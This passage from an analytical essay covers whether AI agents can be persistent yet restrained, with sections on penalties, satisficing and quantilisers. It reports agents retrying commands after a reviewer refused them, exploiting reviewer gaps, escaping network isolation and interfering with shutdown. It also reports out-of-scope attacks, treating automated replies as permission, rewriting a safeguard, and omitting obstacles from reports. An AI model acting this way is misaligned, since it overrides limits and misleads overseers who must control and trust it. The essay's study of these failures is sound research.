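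Some of the improvement probably comes from better recovery. Hägele and colleagues think larger reasoning budgets made errors more consistent because the models got better at going back and correcting themselves, though they couldn't confirm this from the companies' published information. The Hugging Face agents also tried new approaches when old ones failed. But nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed to the growth in METR's horizons. Researchers could do this by putting the same obstacle in tasks of different lengths, with and without notes and restarts, and recording how often each agent returns to the task.

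MIRI's prediction is compatible with the hot mess results because MIRI is describing what an agent must do to finish a long task, while Hägele and colleagues are describing what happens when it fails. An agent could be steady on every task within its ability and erratic on harder ones. As its ability grew, it would become steady on longer tasks, but people would also give it still longer ones, and it would be erratic on those.

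Inconsistent agents can also form a consistent group. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging can't undo actions in the real world, but a company that combines the work of many copies of a model may still remove many of their random errors while keeping the errors they share. The Hugging Face agents joined the attack for different reasons, but they shared a mistaken belief about the scorer and acted on it together for days.

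## Whether persistence can be kept within limits

An agent could become more persistent on long tasks without becoming more willing to harm people who get in its way. People often manage this. A chess player in a lost position may search for a defence for hours, but she won't put a captured rook back on the board while her opponent is away. Stockfish doesn't cheat either, but only because it can choose only from legal moves. A general agent will have far more options than Stockfish, so it would have to refrain from harmful actions that are open to it, as the player does.

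Designers can limit an agent's pursuit of its goal by making certain actions unavailable, by penalising those actions in its objective, or by making the agent optimise less hard.

### Leaving actions out

Leaving an action out of a planner's options is the firmest of these limits, because no objective can make the planner take an action it doesn't have. This works in chess because the list of legal moves covers everything the engine can do. Developers of a language-model agent can only take away tools. They may run it on an isolated computer or withhold passwords, but if it can still write and run programs, it may find another way to do what they meant to exclude.

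The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a later case in which an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused similar work. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. That is sensible during training, but an agent needs internet access for tasks such as ordering tiles for the council's swimming pool.

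Developers can also block actions one at a time. In OpenAI's coding software, a second model reviews certain commands and can refuse to run them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when this reviewer refused a command and told the agent not to try anything similar, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by trying a similar command again. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI released in September 2026, never tried to get round the refusal.

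### Penalising what people object to

Suppose the council's agent gets 100 points if the pool opens on time and loses 50 if it breaks a planning rule. Breaking a rule would guarantee the opening and score 50 points. Following the rules gives a 70% chance of opening on time, which is worth 70 points on average, so the agent follows them. Then it finds a builder who ignores planning rules without telling his clients. Hiring him gives a 95% chance of opening on time, and the agent itself breaks no rule, so this option is worth 95 points on average.

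Raising the penalty to 5,000 points wouldn't help, because the agent never incurs it by hiring the builder. The council could extend the penalty to any breach that results from the agent's decisions, but every building project carries some risk of one. If the penalty were infinite, the agent would do whatever made a breach least likely, which probably means building nothing. A large enough gain would outweigh any finite penalty, as happened with Omohundro's robot once it expected 1,000 more games.

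The main objection to relying on penalties is that a planner treats a penalty as one more drawback to plan around. The better it plans, the more ways it will find to avoid the penalty and keep the gain. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that learns not to get caught lying.

### Stopping at "good enough"

An agent might do less damage if it didn't try for the highest possible score. It could instead "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. A satisficing agent takes the first action it finds that meets a set threshold.

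In the earlier pool example, an ordinary contract gave a 0.72 chance of opening on time, and a contract with a ruinous cancellation fee gave 0.836. An agent satisfied with a 0.8 chance will reject the ordinary contract and accept the ruinous one. If it is satisfied with 0.7, it will take whichever contract it thinks of first.

Lowering a satisficer's threshold makes more actions acceptable, but it never rules any out. Blackmailing the planning officer might be good enough, and so might building a second AI that maximises the chance of opening the pool, which could be easier than managing the project. A satisficer will be safe if it tends to find mild actions first, but the threshold doesn't ensure that it does.

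### Picking from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a method for controlling which actions an agent considers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her work on "quantilizers". She was worried about objectives that leave out something people care about. Her example is an AI whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

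A quantiliser starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the things people do in the same situation. It ranks them by its objective, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, with common actions more likely than rare ones. If ordinary behaviour does harm with probability 0.001 and *q* is 0.1, then

$$P_{\text{quantiliser}}(\text{harm})\le\frac{P_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{harm})}{q}=\frac{0.001}{0.1}=0.01.$$

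For example, there might be 10,000 equally common plans for opening the pool, ten of them harmful. The quantiliser keeps the best 1,000 and picks one at random. In the worst case, all ten harmful plans are among those 1,000, and it has a 1% chance of picking one. A planner that always took the highest-ranked plan would be certain to do harm if that plan were harmful.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The apple is probably safe even though nobody has inspected any of them.

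A quantiliser can also be persistent. Its actions resemble what people usually do, so if its tiler went bankrupt it would probably look for another one, but it would rarely blackmail the planning officer, however well that would work.

The value of *q* determines how closely the quantiliser resembles a planner. If *q* is 1, it imitates ordinary behaviour. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a planner that takes the best action in the distribution. Byrnes thinks impressive abilities come from either imitation or planning, and a quantiliser combines the two in proportions set by *q*.

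### What the bound needs and what it costs

The bound depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour is. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and how to estimate its expected harm and choose an acceptable level of risk. A language model trained on human writing is an obvious candidate, but its rare outputs may be worse than anything people do. If the model does harm with probability 0.01 instead of 0.001, the limit on the probability of harm at *q* = 0.1 rises from 1% to 10%.

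The bound also covers only one choice. An agent that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of harm, has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Some actions are also harmless only because few people take them at once. One trader can safely sell a large block of shares, but if thousands of quantilisers rank the same sale highly, they could cause the crash Taylor wanted to avoid.

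Quantilising reduces performance because the same formula limits brilliant actions as well as harmful ones. Suppose one chess player in a thousand would find the winning move in a difficult position. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 that draws on these players' moves will find it at most 1% of the time. To play it reliably, the quantiliser needs a *q* of 0.001, but then the limit on harm rises to 0.001/0.001 = 1, so harm is no longer limited.

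People who want better results will therefore be tempted to reduce *q*. *Embedded Agency* warns that this will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilisation to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, and its method has a similar setting that somebody has to choose. The paper does not settle when an agent could adjust that setting itself.

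Optimising less hard also does not make an agent more likely to shut down. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the counting argument about power-seeking to other ways of choosing, including quantilisers that pick at random from a top fraction of the possible outcomes, all weighted equally. In the earlier example with three outcomes, an agent that always takes the best one shuts down in a third of cases. Suppose a quantiliser instead picks at random between the best two. Shutdown is one of these in four of the six possible rankings, and the quantiliser then picks it half the time, so it also shuts down in a third of cases.

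Thorstad's objection to counting possible values applies here too. But the example shows that a quantiliser's restraint comes from the distribution it starts with. If people in the agent's position usually stop when someone tells them to, stopping will be among the common actions of a quantiliser that draws on their behaviour. *Embedded Agency* also expresses doubt that a quantiliser would pass its design on to any AI it builds, a property called "tiling".

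### Restraint that is part of the aim

Learned restraint might affect which actions occur to an agent. The hiker at the fallen bridge doesn't calculate what the farmer's crops are worth, because he never thinks of walking through them. The objection that a strong planner will work around its penalties assumes instead that restraint is a separate penalty, which the agent would prefer to avoid.

Leela's policy rated the winning check in Plaskett's Puzzle so low that even a long search failed to find the mate. But the search gives each untried move a bonus that keeps growing as the search goes on. Leela will therefore eventually try any move to which the policy gives some probability, and will play that move if it scores well. So reluctance that exists only in a planner's policy can delay an action that scores well, but a long enough search will overcome it.

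Restraint would last longer if it were part of the aim itself. The chess player at the start of this section wants to beat her opponent at chess. Putting the rook back wouldn't achieve that even if nobody ever found out, so she has no reason to look for a cleverer way to do it. The same is true of an engine whose objective counts only wins by legal moves. If an agent wanted the council to have a pool that the council would approve of even knowing how the agent had got it built, it would regard using the rule-breaking builder as a failure.

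This answers the objection in principle, since planning ability undermines a rule only if the agent would gain by getting round it. It doesn't show that developers can produce an agent with nothing to gain. Training responds only to behaviour, and as long as the council notices everything, an agent that wants its informed approval will behave just like one that wants to avoid complaints.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

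Tests of whether agents accept being switched off show how hard it is to interpret an agent's failure to stay within limits. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task, in some cases even when told to allow it. This looked like the behaviour Omohundro had predicted for a robot that expects someone to unplug it.

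Researchers at Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation. The models had instructions both to complete the task and to accept shutdown, and it wasn't clear which took priority. When the researchers clarified that shutdown came first, the models they tested complied.

If the explanation is right, these models differ from Omohundro's robot because their behaviour depended on what they thought people wanted. The robot's objective counts only wins, so telling it that shutdown comes first would change nothing. That difference is reassuring about these tests, but an agent on a long task will meet many conflicts that nobody thought to settle in advance.

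### How GPT-6 Astra treats its limits

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of what models do when the limits of a task are not fully explicit. It gave them difficult security challenges in a simulation where they could also attack software outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity.

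Astra went out of scope much less often when its instructions were clearer. In early results from the same evaluation, reported in OpenAI's system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. But in a set of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope of its task every time and often went ahead anyway.

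Astra often asked for permission, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra had learned to ask, but in these runs it treated getting permission as a step to complete before carrying on with its plan.

The main doubt about the result is whether Astra would do the same outside a simulation. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified signs that they were. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are unreal, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But in an incident AISI disclosed in 2026, agents also went out of scope on the live internet, taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10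 of 122 runs of a security challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra appeared more restrained than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models were blocked, for example by being denied access, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, though the stakes were mostly low. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard or impossible security problems where an easier but unauthorised way to get the answer was available. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the unauthorised target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

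That last result is the closest these tests come to showing persistence without ruthlessness. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on this kind of trap but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the restraint seems to have carried over to a new situation. It didn't carry over reliably to AISI's simulation, where the limit was also implicit. Astra therefore seems to have learned restraints that work only in some situations, rather than a general tendency to stay within the limits of its task.

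OpenAI found a similar pattern when it had the two models redo parts of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a safeguard blocked the release of a change that a user urgently wanted, and Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed, which is a safe assumption in chess because the rules are complete.

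### When persistence and overreach rise together

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to train a model to be both persistent and restrained. The company decided in late September not to release it. Digital Trends reports that the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. But it was also more likely to continue without asking the user, and it sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe.

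Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

MIRI would expect this, since it thinks the persistence that makes an AI useful will also work against people's attempts to limit it. But on OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and overreached less, so capability and overreach don't always increase together. OpenAI hasn't said what caused the change in GPT-6.1. Training that rewarded finishing the task more than it penalised overreach could explain it without any deeper connection between the two.

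Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Such omissions make limits harder to maintain, because people can't judge how an agent got past an obstacle if they don't know it met one.
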